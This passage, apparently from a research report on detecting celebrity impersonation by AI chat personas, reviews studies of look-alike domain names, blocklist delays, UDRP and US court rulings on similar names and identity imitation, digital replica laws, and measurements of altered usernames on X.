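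The limit of three substitutions made little difference. The researchers tried all 52,008 possible look-alikes of Microsoft's and PayPal's domains and found only one registered name that the limit had excluded. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019) showed in *ShamFinder* that the choice of character list matters much more. They drew 52,457 characters as small black-and-white images and paired those that differed by at most four pixels. They then compared 955,512 .com domains containing non-English characters with the names of 10,000 popular sites.

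The official Unicode list found 436 look-alikes, the image-based list found 3,110, and the two together found 3,280. A checker that used only the official list would have missed 87% of the combined total, and one that used only the image-based list would have missed 170 look-alikes.

Paid volunteers rated character pairs from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). On average, they found pairs from the new list more confusing than pairs from the official one, so the extra matches weren't just the result of a looser standard. Pairs that differed by four pixels scored 3.57, and pairs that differed by five scored 2.57.

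The gap would be smaller on a persona platform that removes accents before comparing names. Most of the new look-alikes for "o", for example, were accented versions of the letter. Suzuki and colleagues compared only names of equal length, so their method can't find "rn" in place of "m", or a look-alike with a word added. Only some of the 3,280 look-alike domains were malicious.

Browsers can defend against look-alike names by displaying a suspicious address in Punycode, an encoding that uses only plain letters, digits and hyphens, so that "facébook" appears as "xn--facbook-dya". Firefox and Chrome extended this to many names that mix alphabets after a widely read blog post described the attack in April 2017. Hu and colleagues tested browsers in 2021 and found ways past the rules in every one. Of 1,855 real look-alike domains, Chrome showed Punycode for 64.1%, Safari for 9.7% and Firefox for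 6.1%, according to the website Punycoder. The researchers had already identified these look-alikes, so the share caught among all look-alikes could be lower.

### Names with added words

Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) carried out the first large study of combosquatting in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They searched 468 billion records of domain lookups from 2011 to 2016 for names that combined one of 268 popular US trademarks, correctly spelled, with other text. They found 2.7 million such names, or about 10,000 per trademark. Combosquatting domains were roughly 100 times as common as typosquatting domains aimed at the same trademarks.

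In 40% of cases the registrant had added a single word or fragment, and half of the domains had at most eight extra characters. The most common words included "free", "online" and "store". Many others suited the target's business, such as "vote" and "president" for names in politics. The persona name "Taylor Swift Bestie" similarly adds one short word to a real name.

Someone can add any words to a name, so there are far more possible additions than misspellings. The ratio of 100 to 1 also depends partly on how the variants are defined. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2018), Tian, Jan and colleagues counted added words only if a hyphen joined them to the brand. They found 371,354 of these domains and 166,152 misspellings, a ratio of about two to one. The studies also covered different brands. Added words were the most common variant in both, but the ratios differ too much for either to predict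 the ratio for personas.

Kintis and colleagues also removed trademarks that are short or are common words, because these match too many unrelated domain names. The letters of AT&T appear in "attorney", IKEA in "bikeandride" and Cisco in "sanfrancisco". Tian and colleagues kept such names, and the five brands with the most matches were Vice (39,343), Porn, BT, Apple and Ford. A persona platform can't leave out people with short names like Cher, so the cleaner results of the 2017 study apply best to people with long, distinctive names.

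### How many similar names are abusive

Of the 2.7 million combosquatting domains, 21,173 (0.8%) appeared in at least one source of known abuse, such as a public blocklist or a record of malicious software. To look for abuse that these sources had missed, Kintis and colleagues had software visit more than a million of the domains. They labelled 8,700 screenshots by hand and applied each label to other pages that looked the same.

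On this measure, 13.4% of the pages were malicious. About 70% of the malicious pages were trademark abuse, such as shops selling their own goods under a famous name. Phishing and other attempts to trick visitors made up about 15% of the malicious pages, or 2% of all the pages.

Tian and colleagues looked for phishing among 657,663 domains that resembled the names of 702 brands. A little over half of the domains were live. A program trained on known phishing pages flagged 1,741 of them. The researchers checked each one and confirmed 1,175 as phishing because the page imitated the brand and contained a form for entering personal information. Only about 0.2% of the domains that a rule against similar names would have blocked were therefore confirmed as phishing.

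Examining the pages raised precision from 0.2% to 67%, which suggests that a persona platform could gain a lot by reading the description as well as the name. The program read the text in screenshots because many phishing pages hide brand names from software that inspects only the code. It must have missed some pages, so the count of 1,175 phishing domains is a minimum. Of these domains, 318 showed the phishing page only to phones and 267 only to desktop computers, so a check from a desktop alone would have missed 27% of them.

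The results of the main studies differ largely because the researchers counted different things as abuse.

| Study | Names examined | What counted as abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agten and colleagues | 17,172 live misspellings | Any page that profited from the error, including adverts | 79% |
| Szurdi and colleagues | 4.7 million misspellings | A Google Safe Browsing warning | 0.4% |
| Holgers and colleagues | 399 homoglyph domains | A copied site that asked for sensitive information | 0% |
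| Kintis and colleagues | 2.7 million names with added words | A record in a source of known abuse | 0.8% |
| Kintis and colleagues | Sampled pages from such names | Phishing, scams, affiliate fraud or trademark abuse | 13% |
| Tian and colleagues | 657,663 names of all types | Phishing confirmed by hand | 0.2% |

The most relevant row for personas depends on the platform's rules. Cantina prohibits unauthorised imitation of real people, so a persona called "Taylor Swift Bestie" may break its rules even if it deceives nobody, and name matching there could have a precision much higher than 0.2%. If a platform bans only deception, the name is weaker evidence of a violation, and the low figures are a better guide.

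Some look-alike domains belong to the brand itself, because companies often register variants of their own names before squatters can. For example, 68% of the live domains that resembled the name of Shutterfly, a photo-printing company, led to its real site, compared with 1.7% across all the brands that Tian and colleagues studied. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026), a paper on tracing look-alike domains to their owners, also notes that big US companies differ widely in how many variants they register. Similarly, a name check on a persona platform couldn't distinguish an official Taylor Swift persona from an imitation.

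### What domain blocklists miss

A domain blocklist, unlike an identity blocklist, contains addresses that someone has already identified as dangerous. It therefore works more like a system of user reports, and new domains can stay off it for a long time.

Tian and colleagues looked up their 1,175 phishing domains in PhishTank, eCrimeX and the more than 70 blocklists that VirusTotal combines. At least a month after the researchers first found the pages, 91.5% of the domains were on none of these lists. In September 2018, about five months after the first visit, 1,075 domains were still online and only 60 of them were on a blocklist. Chrome and Safari also showed warnings more often on a laptop than on a phone.

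Kintis and colleagues found similar delays for domains with added words. A fifth of the abusive domains appeared on a public blocklist almost 100 days after their first recorded lookup. Almost 60% of the abusive domains stayed active for more than 1,000 days. A security company's spam trap, a set of email accounts created to attract junk mail, was much faster. More than half of the domains it caught had first appeared in the lookup records that day or a few days earlier. The trap received the messages that attackers used to advertise their domains, so detection didn't depend on complaints.

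These delays also affect the 0.8% figure for combosquatting. If the sources of known abuse missed as much as the blocklists in the 2018 study did, the true share of abusive domains could be several times higher.

### Why recall is seldom known

To measure recall, researchers need a full set of imitations, including those with names that look nothing like the original. Most of these studies instead start from a rule that predicts variants, so they find only the variants it predicts. If Taylor Swift's domain had been a target in four of the studies, each rule would have found a different set of imitations.

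| Domain name | Agten | Szurdi | Kintis | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tailorswift | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| taylorswift-bestie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| taylorswiftbestie | No | No | Yes | No |
| tailorswiftbestie | No | No | No | No |
| erastoursinger | No | No | No | No |

Agten and colleagues would have missed "tailorswift" because they allowed only substitutions of neighbouring keys, and "i" is not next to "y". Szurdi and colleagues would have caught it because they allowed any substitution. Tian and colleagues would have caught it by luck. They searched for names that a computer memory error could produce by changing one binary digit, and the codes for "y" and "i" differ by one digit. None of the four rules catches a misspelling combined with an added word, which a persona creator could easily think of.

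Starting with known abuse and then checking the names gives a better estimate of recall. Tian and colleagues did this with 6,755 web addresses reported to PhishTank. In 91% of them, the domain name did not resemble the brand. The other 599 included 592 with added words, four with look-alike characters and three with misspellings. A perfect search for the five types of variant would therefore have caught only 9% of the reported addresses. Many of the pages were on free hosting services, where the domain belongs to the host.

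*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a brand name in 33.9% of the phishing domains in its dataset, compared with the earlier figure of 9%. It also counted names placed in front of the main domain, as in "usps-security.example", which Tian and colleagues ignored, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. The 2025 study counted altered spellings separately, using software that generates variants of the 200 most targeted brands. Like the earlier studies, it would miss any misspelling that was not among the generated variants.

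Both samples contain only phishing that somebody noticed. None of the 1,175 domains that Tian and colleagues confirmed was in PhishTank, so reports and name searches can find almost entirely different sets. Still, the two studies suggest that many phishers don't need the brand in the address, because they can imitate it in the message and on the page. Similarly, the maker of a persona called "The Eras Tour Singer" can use its description and picture to imitate the real singer.

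### Did registrants change tactics?

If defences against misspellings had pushed registrants towards added words, combosquatting should have grown as typosquatting declined. Kintis and colleagues found that the number of combosquatting domains, and of lookups for them, rose steadily from 2011, while lookups of typosquatting domains did not grow in the same way. But the number of combosquatting domains known to be abusive stayed roughly stable. They also didn't follow individual registrants, so they couldn't tell whether the same people had switched methods.

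Typosquatting persisted. Agten and colleagues found about 10,500 active malicious domains on an average day, with little change over seven months. Squatters gave up old names about as fast as they registered new ones. Szurdi and colleagues found that the number of registered misspellings grew much more slowly in 2012 and 2013 for the 10,000 most popular sites than for less popular ones, although many misspellings of the popular sites were still available. They suggested that enforcement or squatters' preferences could explain the difference.

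There is better evidence that squatters changed their targets. Agten and colleagues found much more typosquatting of long names and less popular sites than a 2008 study had. The squatters were most likely responding to a shortage of short names rather than to a filter, since squatters or brand owners already held over 75% of the possible misspellings of names with up to eight characters.

Price also seemed to affect typosquatting, which was much less common under Brazil's and Japan's national domains, at about $43 and $107 a year, than under others that cost less than $15. Squatters had little reason to pay more while cheap names were available elsewhere, so the higher prices may have moved some of the activity instead of preventing it.

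Some registrants tried many variants at once. One credit card scam used domains that put "activatemycr", "activatemycre", "activatemycred" and longer versions of the phrase before "bankofamerica". This seems to be an attempt to cover many possibilities, and there is no sign that each name was registered because the previous one was lost. The data show that misspellings and added words were in use at the same time. Some registrants may have moved from one to the other because defences improved, but none of these studies tested that directly.

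### What carries over to personas

Much typosquatting depends on people mistyping web addresses. Typing errors matter less on a persona platform, where users mostly browse listings, search or follow links. A persona creator who misspells a name is more likely to be avoiding a filter than waiting for someone to mistype it, so the most common typing errors in domain data may not be the most common misspellings in persona names.

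*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested whether people noticed misspelled links in emails. Among participants with no help beyond the browser's normal display of the address, 61% to 91% fell for each misspelling, including "googie" and "mircosoft". With a typing task, 7% to 25% did. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020), a survey of research, describes another user study in which swapped and substituted letters deceived people more effectively than added ones. Users would probably overlook many misspelled persona names too, although some knowingly choose to talk to an imitation.

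Creators who want fans to find a persona through search have a reason to add words to the name rather than swap its letters. "Taylor Swift Bestie" should still appear when a fan searches for "Taylor Swift", but a version with a Cyrillic "а" may not, unless the platform's search treats it as a Latin "a". Combosquatters, who register domains that add words to a brand name, also keep the name intact, but for a different reason. Hardly anyone would type the extra words by accident, so combosquatters have to attract visitors through emails, social networks and other links, where a recognisable name helps.

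Squatters pay for each domain, while a user whose name is rejected on a persona platform can usually enter another immediately. Persona creators could therefore test more variants than squatters do, including the combinations that the domain studies didn't look for.

The number of similar names doesn't show much about how many people encounter them. In the university study, 399 look-alike domains received no visits from 828 computers in nine days. Likewise, one misspelled Taylor Swift persona with a million conversations could matter more than a thousand that nobody has opened. A persona platform can measure this directly by counting each persona's conversations.

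## Legal decisions on similar names and on imitation without a name

Public records show that millions of similar domain names exist. Panels of legal experts decide case by case which ones their holders should lose, under a policy called the UDRP. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, adopted the policy in 1999. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that proposed it, runs many of the cases and has handled more than 80,000 so far.

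Panellists don't have to follow earlier decisions, but they usually stay within the consensus views that WIPO collects in its Overview. The current version, 3.1, replaced the 2017 edition and refers to more than 1,400 decisions. A similar name is grounds for bringing a dispute, but the result usually depends on whether the holder has a legitimate interest in the name and why they registered it. A program that compares names can't determine either of these.

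### The three elements

The person or company that complains has to prove all three of the following:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trade mark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain name.
3. The holder registered the domain name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

If the complaint succeeds, the panel can transfer the domain name to the complainant or cancel it.

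The first element is the closest to what an identity blocklist does. The panel compares the domain name with the trade mark and asks whether it can recognise one in the other, and it may also consider how they sound. The test is easy to pass. WIPO lists letters replaced by neighbouring keys, swapped letters, look-alike characters, accents and inserted terms among the changes that leave a name confusingly similar. Panels have ordered transfers of "facenook", "halliburt0n" with a zero, "sıemens" with a dotless "ı", and "arnerisure", which imitates the insurer Amerisure with "rn" in place of "m".

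Added words don't help the holder at this stage either. In a 2024 case, the company that manages Taylor Swift's trade marks won taylorswift-merch.shop. Three of the four common evasions therefore rarely defeat a complaint on the first element. The exception is paraphrase, since a complaint about erastoursinger.com, for example, would have to rely on a trade mark in the tour's title.

For the second element, the complainant must make a plausible case that the holder lacks a legitimate interest. The holder must then produce evidence of one. According to WIPO, the policy gives three examples of a defence. The holder may have used the name for a genuine business, or prepared to, before hearing of the dispute. The holder may be commonly known by that name. Or the holder may be making fair or non-commercial use of it, without trying to mislead consumers for profit or damage the trade mark's reputation.

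The policy also gives four examples of bad faith, which the panel went through in WIPO's *Bruce Springsteen -v- Jeff Burgar and Bruce Springsteen Club* (2001):

- registering the name mainly to sell or rent it to the trade mark owner or a competitor
- repeatedly registering names to stop trade mark owners from using them
- registering the name mainly to disrupt a competitor's business
- attracting visitors for profit by creating confusion about who runs or endorses the site

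A persona platform rarely has this kind of evidence when a user submits a name. It may know what else the user has created, which could reveal a pattern, but it can't see how the persona will behave in future conversations.

### Whose name counts

The UDRP protects trade marks, so people can complain about the use of their own names only if those names work as trade marks. A registered trade mark is enough. Without one, a complainant has to show that the public associates the name with particular goods or services, as it does with many singers and authors.

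Fame alone is not enough to win a domain name complaint. According to WIPO, a business leader or politician who has never used their name in trade would probably fail, even if the website is clearly about them. Complaints failed over the names of Meg Whitman, a business executive who was preparing to run for governor of California, and Vanisha Mittal, a member of a wealthy industrial family. Malala Yousafzai, the education campaigner, won malalayousafzai.com in a 2024 case.

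Most private individuals have no such rights, so UDRP decisions provide little evidence about them, even though they are the people JanitorAI's rules are mainly meant to protect.

### Four identical names

In four early cases, the domain name was identical to the name of a well-known performer or writer. Exact matching would have flagged all four, but the complainants won only two.

In *Julia Fiona Roberts v. Russell Boyd* (2000), a WIPO panel decided that the actress Julia Roberts had unregistered trade mark rights in her name and transferred juliaroberts.com to her. Boyd had registered the domain in 1998 and admitted that he chose it because of her. His website originally had little to do with her and at one point showed a photograph of a different woman. The panel found evidence of bad faith in his registration of more than 50 other domain names, including alpacino.com, and in his auction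 of juliaroberts.com on eBay, where he received an offer of $2,550.

Mark Hogarth, a research fellow at Cambridge, registered domains in the names of about 130 writers in early 2000. He said he wanted to build websites about their work. But he had also written to the agent of the novelist Joanna Trollope, offering her the domains for 3% of her gross book sales in 1999 and mentioning a plan to auction the names as a bundle. The novelist Jeanette Winterson complained about three domains that used her name. The panel in WIPO's *Jeanette Winterson v. Mark Hogarth* (2000) accepted that she had unregistered rights and rejected Hogarth's account, partly because of the planned auction. A panel in a later case, WIPO (2001), noted that he had registered and used the names in bad faith.

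The singer Sting had less success with sting.com, which Michael Urvan had registered in 1995. Urvan produced evidence that he played online games as "sting" or "=sting=". In WIPO's *Gordon Sumner, p/k/a Sting v Michael Urvan* (2000), the panellist considered this evidence too weak to establish a legitimate interest, since many people probably used the same nickname. He also doubted that the singer had trade mark rights in an ordinary English word.

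However, Sting had not proved bad faith. Urvan had offered to sell the domain, apparently for $25,000, but said that Sting's lawyer had contacted him first. The domain had also led to a gun sales site for a while, which Urvan blamed on a mistake by his web service provider. The panellist found the evidence as consistent with an innocent registration as with a dishonest one, and Sting lost because he had the burden of proof.

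Madonna, whose name is also an ordinary word, won madonna.com the same year. A lawyer quoted in E-Commerce Times' *Madonna Wins Domain Name Dispute* attributed the different outcomes to the domain holders' conduct. Urvan had long owned his domain and had used it for material unrelated to the musician or to pornography.

In the Springsteen case, Jeff Burgar had registered brucespringsteen.com in 1996 under the name "Bruce Springsteen Club" and used it to send visitors to his own site, celebrity1000.com. Two of the three panellists decided this would not mislead people, because a search for the singer returned thousands of pages and users knew most were unofficial. They also noted that Springsteen's record company had been able to register brucespringsteen.net. The third panellist, Richard Page, thought many people would skip the search and type the .com address, expecting the official site.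 Page had presided over the Roberts case, which the majority criticised.

| Domain name | Legitimate interest? | Bad faith proved? | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| juliaroberts.com | No | Yes | Succeeded |
| jeanettewinterson.com | No | Yes | Succeeded |
| sting.com | No | No | Failed |
| brucespringsteen.com | Yes | No | Failed |

The Springsteen majority also doubted that the UDRP was meant to protect personal names. Another WIPO panel soon pointed out that this doubt had not been necessary to the decision, and that a succession of panels had accepted that authors and performers could have rights in their names. Burgar's business Alberta Hot Rods later lost tomcruise.com and halleberry.com. Because panels can reach different results about the same kind of conduct, their decisions are an imperfect standard for testing a filter.

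### One letter apart

Disputes over names that differ by a single letter have equally mixed outcomes. The table gives the edit-distance similarity for eight disputes, ignoring endings such as ".com". The first four outcomes and the Mapfre and Amegy findings come from the panels' comparisons or orders, while the other two depended on how the holder used the name.

| Trade mark | Domain name | Similarity | What the panel decided |
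|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Wimpey | tay1orwimpey | 92% | Transfer |
| Harry Winston | hairywinston | 92% | Complaint denied |
| Sodexo | sodexxo | 86% | Transfer |
| Humana | humanna | 86% | Transfer |
| Mapfre | mapfree | 86% | Not confusingly similar |
| Amegy | amogy | 80% | Not confusingly similar |
| Truworths | trueworths | 90% | Similar, but no bad faith |
| Churchill | churchhill | 90% | Similar, but no bad faith |

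No threshold separates the successful complaints from the others. A platform that set its limit at 86% would flag "sodexxo" and "mapfree" alike.

Some panels considered how the changed letter affected the meaning. The majority in the Mapfre case read the domain as "map free" and thought visitors would expect free maps, according to Safenames' *UDRP first element* (2021). Another panel found "MorningSafe" not confusingly similar to MorningSave, because English speakers would notice the different word. Those two names score 91% for similarity, the same as "Tailor Swift" and "Taylor Swift".

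The panel in the Amegy case took pronunciation into account when it contrasted "amogy" with "amegey", which an earlier panel had found confusingly similar to the same trade mark. Each is one edit from "Amegy", but the "o" changes the pronunciation and the extra "e" barely does. The panel also noticed that Google searches for "amegy" and "amogy" gave very different results. A name check could use these clues by comparing pronunciation or testing whether a search engine treats the submitted name as a misspelling of the listed one.

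In the National Arbitration Forum case *Churchill Insurance Co. Ltd. v. Churchhill Financial Services, Ltd*, a British insurer disputed the domain churchhill.com with a company whose own name had an extra "h". One panellist argued that an objective reader would see the words "church" and "hill" in the domain, but the others accepted that the names were confusingly similar. Similarity did not settle the matter because, according to Safenames, the facts showed no deceptive or bad-faith use. A persona platform would face the same problem if someone really named Tailor Swift made a persona of himself.

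In the WIPO case *Truworths Ltd v. saichao dong* (2020), a South African company complained about trueworths.com, which led to a Chinese-language gambling site. The panel agreed that the names were similar but thought this was probably a coincidence, since the site had nothing to do with the company's business.

The lawyer Gerald Levine criticised this reasoning in CircleID's *Confusingly Similar But No Likelihood of Confusion in UDRP*. The holder had never answered the complaint, had about 2,200 domain names that led to betting sites, and had moved the disputed one to another registrar after learning of a possible challenge. Levine thought the panel had preferred guesses about how the holder chose names to the evidence in front of it. The holder's large collection may mean that he targeted well-known names, or that he registered so many names that one was bound to resemble a trade mark.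 The same ambiguity would arise with a user who creates thousands of personas.

### Fans and critics

Many fan-made personas openly use a celebrity's name, so the rules on fan sites are particularly relevant. Panels generally don't let fans use a domain name identical to the trade mark, even for a genuine fan site, because visitors may think the celebrity runs or endorses the site. If the fan adds a word, as in "celebrity-fan", panels usually accept that the fan has a legitimate interest as long as the use is fair overall, according to WIPO. The site must be genuine and clearly distinct from any official one.

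The added word can help or hurt the holder's case. According to WIPO, a country name or a word like "buy" tends to suggest an official site, while a word like "sucks" signals that the trade mark owner has no connection with the site. Words such as "tours" or "collector" fall in between, and panels have to look at the website to decide. They consider, for example, whether it has a prominent disclaimer, whether it links to the official site, and whether the holder has a pattern of registering other people's trade marks.

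A persona platform could use a similar rule and treat "Official Taylor Swift" as riskier than "Taylor Swift Fan Bot". This would avoid some of the false positives that come from flagging every name that contains a listed one. But imitators could add "fan" to the name to evade the rule. Panels guard against this by asking whether the claimed purpose is a pretext, which requires them to examine the site itself.

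Panels apply similar rules to criticism. They ask whether it is genuine or a cover for some other motive, such as commercial gain, but don't judge whether it is accurate. A critic who registers a domain name made up of the trade mark plus "sucks" will usually have a legitimate interest, but one who registers the plain trade mark or a misspelling of it probably won't, because using that address impersonates the owner.

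The 2017 edition recorded an exception for some disputes between Americans, in which panels applied US constitutional free speech protections and let critics keep an identical name. Version 3.1 drops that passage and describes a move towards the same principles everywhere. The Springsteen decision, which let a third party keep the singer's exact name, fits the current consensus even less well than it fit the earlier one.

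### Misspellings and personal names in US courts

Trade mark owners can also sue in the United States under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999. They must prove that the domain name's holder had a bad-faith intent to profit from the trade mark. A court can award between $1,000 and $100,000 for each domain name, which a UDRP panel can't do.

In *Shields v. Zuccarini* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the Act covers deliberate misspellings. Joseph Shields published animations at joecartoon.com, and John Zuccarini registered five variations, including joecarton.com and joescartoons.com. Visitors to Zuccarini's sites were trapped in a series of adverts, and he earned between 10 and 25 cents for each click. After Shields sued, Zuccarini replaced the adverts with pages that protested against cruelty to animals in the cartoons. The court did not believe that protest had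 been his purpose, and it upheld damages of $10,000 for each of the five names.

*Lamparello v. Falwell* (2005) involved a similar misspelling but had the opposite result. Christopher Lamparello registered fallwell.com, with an extra "l", to criticise what the preacher Jerry Falwell said about gay people. He stated on the site that it had no connection with Falwell, and he sold nothing there, although for a time he linked to a book on Amazon. A UDRP panel ordered him to give up the name. Lamparello then went to court, and the appeals court let him keep it because it found that nobody who read the site would think Falwell had written it, and that Lamparello had no bad-faith intent to profit.

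Both domains were obvious misspellings of the originals, and both holders claimed to be protesting. The cases differed in the evidence about the holders' motives, including the adverts on Zuccarini's sites and the timing of his protest. The result can also depend heavily on the rules. A panel following the Overview's current approach to misspelled names would probably still rule against Lamparello.

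A separate federal provision, 15 U.S.C. 8131, protects the names of living people whether or not the names are trade marks. It applies to anyone who registers another person's name, or one that is "substantially and confusingly similar", as a domain name without consent and with the specific intent to profit by selling the domain. The person named can ask a court to cancel the domain or transfer it to them. Some names connected with copyrighted works, such as films and books, are exempt.

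This provision helps private individuals, whom the UDRP mostly leaves out, but its intent requirement is narrow. It would not cover someone who registers a former colleague's name to mock him and never tries to sell it. The same test would also exclude most persona creators, who publish personas to talk to or to attract an audience, and seldom to sell the name back to its owner.

### Why success rates are not error rates

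Complainants filed a record number of domain name cases with WIPO in 2025, more than the 6,192 filed in 2023. In recent years, panels have ordered a transfer or cancellation in roughly 95% of the cases they decided. Domain holders did better at the start, winning 17% of one batch of decisions in 2000, up from about 10% before, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Trade mark owners choose which names to complain about. They have to pay a fee, prepare evidence and prove bad faith, so they have good reason to ignore harmless names and doubtful cases. Many holders never respond, which leaves the panel with only one side's evidence. The decisions therefore don't show that 95% of similar names are abusive.

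Suppose a company finds 1,000 domain names that resemble its own, of which 100 are abusive. It complains about the 20 most blatant and wins 19 cases. Its success rate is 95%, but a filter that blocked all 1,000 names would have a precision of 10%.

Szurdi and colleagues counted 4.7 million similar names, more than 50 times the number of cases WIPO has handled in over 25 years. The gap between similar names and disputes about them is even larger, because those cases also include disputes about identical names and added words.

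The decisions can't be used to measure recall either, because trade mark owners don't file complaints about imitations they never noticed, and the UDRP has no remedy for a phishing page at an address unrelated to the brand. The 5% of complaints that fail are not a false positive rate, because a complaint can fail for lack of evidence, as Sting's did, even if the domain holder acted dishonestly.

Some complainants use the process in bad faith to try to take a domain from its rightful holder, which lawyers call reverse domain name hijacking. Panels find this in only a few dozen cases a year, but that count doesn't include holders who gave up a name because they could not afford to defend it. A persona platform that removes characters after complaints could face the same kind of abuse, for example from a celebrity who wants to remove a parody.

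The decisions are more useful as difficult examples. A platform could test whether its check can distinguish pairs like "sodexxo" and "mapfree". The platform would still need a random sample of its own personas to measure how often the check makes mistakes.

### Imitation without a name

The WIPO panellist in the Sting case noted that the 1999 report on which ICANN based the UDRP deliberately left out personality rights, partly because national laws on them varied too much. Many US states protect these interests through a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Courts have had to decide whether someone can take another person's identity without using that person's name or recognisable face.

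*Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (1974) concerned a racing driver who was recognised by his car. Lothar Motschenbacher had decorated his cars for years with distinctive pinstripes and an oval background for the number 11. A cigarette commercial used a photograph of his car in which viewers couldn't make out the driver's face. The advertisers had changed the number to 71 and added a spoiler with the name of the cigarettes. A lower court thought that nobody could identify him, but the appeals court disagreed because some people had recognised the car and assumed that he was driving it. Changing the number was much like misspelling a persona's name, and it didn't prevent recognition because the other details remained.

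*Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) concerned "Here's Johnny", the phrase an announcer used every night to introduce the television host Johnny Carson. A Michigan company used the phrase as the name of its toilet rental business and added the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". The owner admitted that he had chosen the phrase because people associated it with Carson.

The appeals court ruled for Carson on the right of publicity, although it agreed that customers were unlikely to think he was involved in the business. It also said that the company could have called itself "J. William Carson Portable Toilet" without violating that right, since this would have used his name but not his identity as a celebrity. A name blocklist would miss "Here's Johnny" and might wrongly flag "J. William Carson". One judge dissented, arguing that the decision took a common phrase out of public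 use merely because people associated it with a celebrity.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler, deciding that California law forbids advertisers to deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. Ford's advertising agency had wanted Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not mention Midler. California's statute did not help her because it covered only the use of her actual voice, so the court relied on common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions.

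*White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992) went furthest in protecting people from imitation without a name. Samsung's advert, set in the future, showed a robot in a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The robot did not have the face of Vanna White, the show's hostess, and the court decided that it was not her "likeness" under California's statute but that she could still sue under common law. Each detail alone did little to identify her, but together they could refer only to her. Samsung itself had called the advert the "Vanna White" advert.

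The same reasoning fits a persona that gives a singer's age, home town, tour and favourite number under an invented name. A reader who sees these details together recognises her immediately, but a filter that checks each field separately may find nothing. The courts considered whether people had recognised the plaintiff and whether the imitator had intended them to, rather than relying on a measure of similarity. A platform could apply the first test by asking several readers, or a language model, whom a persona depicts.

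The White decision also drew the best-known objection to protecting identity so broadly. When the full appeals court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in dissent that "overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it." He pointed out that the game show set, not the robot's clothes, brought White to mind, so the ruling gave her control over references to a role that someone else had created. In his view, it let celebrities object to anything that reminded the public of them, which would restrict parody and leave creators with less material to build on.

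His objection applies strongly to a persona filter. Anyone who writes an original game show hostess will use some of the details that evoke White, and a filter that flags every resemblance would block many invented characters. The four cases involved the promotion of products, so they don't establish that a free persona made for conversation or satire violates the same right. They also involved well-known people. A private person would find it harder to prove that a persona had used their identity, because fewer people would recognise them from a description, even if friends and colleagues did so at once.

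### Laws on digital replicas

Newer laws deal directly with computer-generated imitations. They define the imitation mainly by how it looks or sounds.

| US law | In force since | What makes the person identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 2024 | For voices, a sound that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, whether real or simulated |
| California's AB 1836, on deceased personalities | January 2025 | A highly realistic representation, readily identifiable as the person's voice or visual likeness |
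| Illinois's amended Right of Publicity Act | January 2025 | A voice, image or likeness that a reasonable person would believe is that of the particular individual |
| The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images | May 2025, with platforms' removal duties from May 2026 | A face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark |

California's AB 2602, also in force since January 2025, uses a similar definition to limit contracts that let companies replace a performer's work with a digital replica. It regulates these contracts, so it doesn't give platforms a general rule for personas.

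These definitions cover a persona's picture and voice better than its text. A chatbot that speaks in a convincing copy of Taylor Swift's voice could meet several of the definitions. One that only writes in her style, under the name "The Eras Tour Singer", would probably meet none, because it has neither a voice nor a visual likeness. Tennessee also protects names, but that doesn't help if the creator omits the name. Samsung's robot would not count as a digital replica in California, because it was not a highly realistic image of White. The older common law can therefore cover some imitations that the new statutes don't.

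Legal coverage can also depend on how a persona delivers its words. Illinois's definition requires the replica to be fixed in a sound recording or audiovisual work, so it may not cover a live voice call that nobody records. California's definition includes transmissions as well as recordings and images.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, used a definition close to California's but applied it to the living as well as the dead. It would have required some online services to remove an unauthorised replica after a complaint and to use digital fingerprints to find other copies. A fingerprint identifies a particular recording or image, so a newly generated picture of the same person, or a new clip in the same voice, would have a different fingerprint.

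## Measurements of imitation accounts and AI personas

Social media accounts resemble AI personas more closely than domain names do, because they have a name, a picture and a description. Researchers have counted accounts with altered names on X and other networks, and have run similar searches in AI app stores. One study of Character.AI compared a list of known names with what human readers recognised, a rare direct test of name matching on personas.

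Most social networks give each account a unique username, such as @taylorswift13, and a display name that any number of accounts can share. A persona's name works like a display name. Studies of usernames therefore have the same weakness as studies of domain names, since they show what people do when the exact name is already taken.

### Altered usernames on X

*Username Squatting on Online Social Networks* (Lepipas, Borovykh and Demetriou, 2024) describes a search for imitations of 97 of the most popular accounts on X, then called Twitter. Most of the accounts belonged to entertainers and athletes. The researchers' software, UsernameCrazy, altered each username in ten ways, such as adding digits or underscores at either end, dropping or swapping vowels, and using look-alike characters. It also repeated and combined these changes, producing 851,682 possible usernames. The researchers then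 checked three times which of them existed.

| Date | Active accounts | Suspended accounts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 41,546 | 10,208 |
| May 2022 | 43,349 | 11,384 |
| November 2022 | 43,994 | 11,827 |

About 6% of the generated names were in use or suspended in October 2021. The paper's table lists 153 of these accounts as active and its text lists them as suspended, but the total is the same. The rise in suspensions is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the problem is growing, because suspended accounts accumulate over time and the total can rise even if fewer people create imitations.

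Two raters examined 1,400 active accounts, chosen at random from those with a face or an avatar as their picture. They labelled 838 (60%) benign and 540 (39%) suspicious, and could not decide on 22. The benign accounts either belonged to people with no connection to the celebrity or said they were fan or parody accounts, which X allows.

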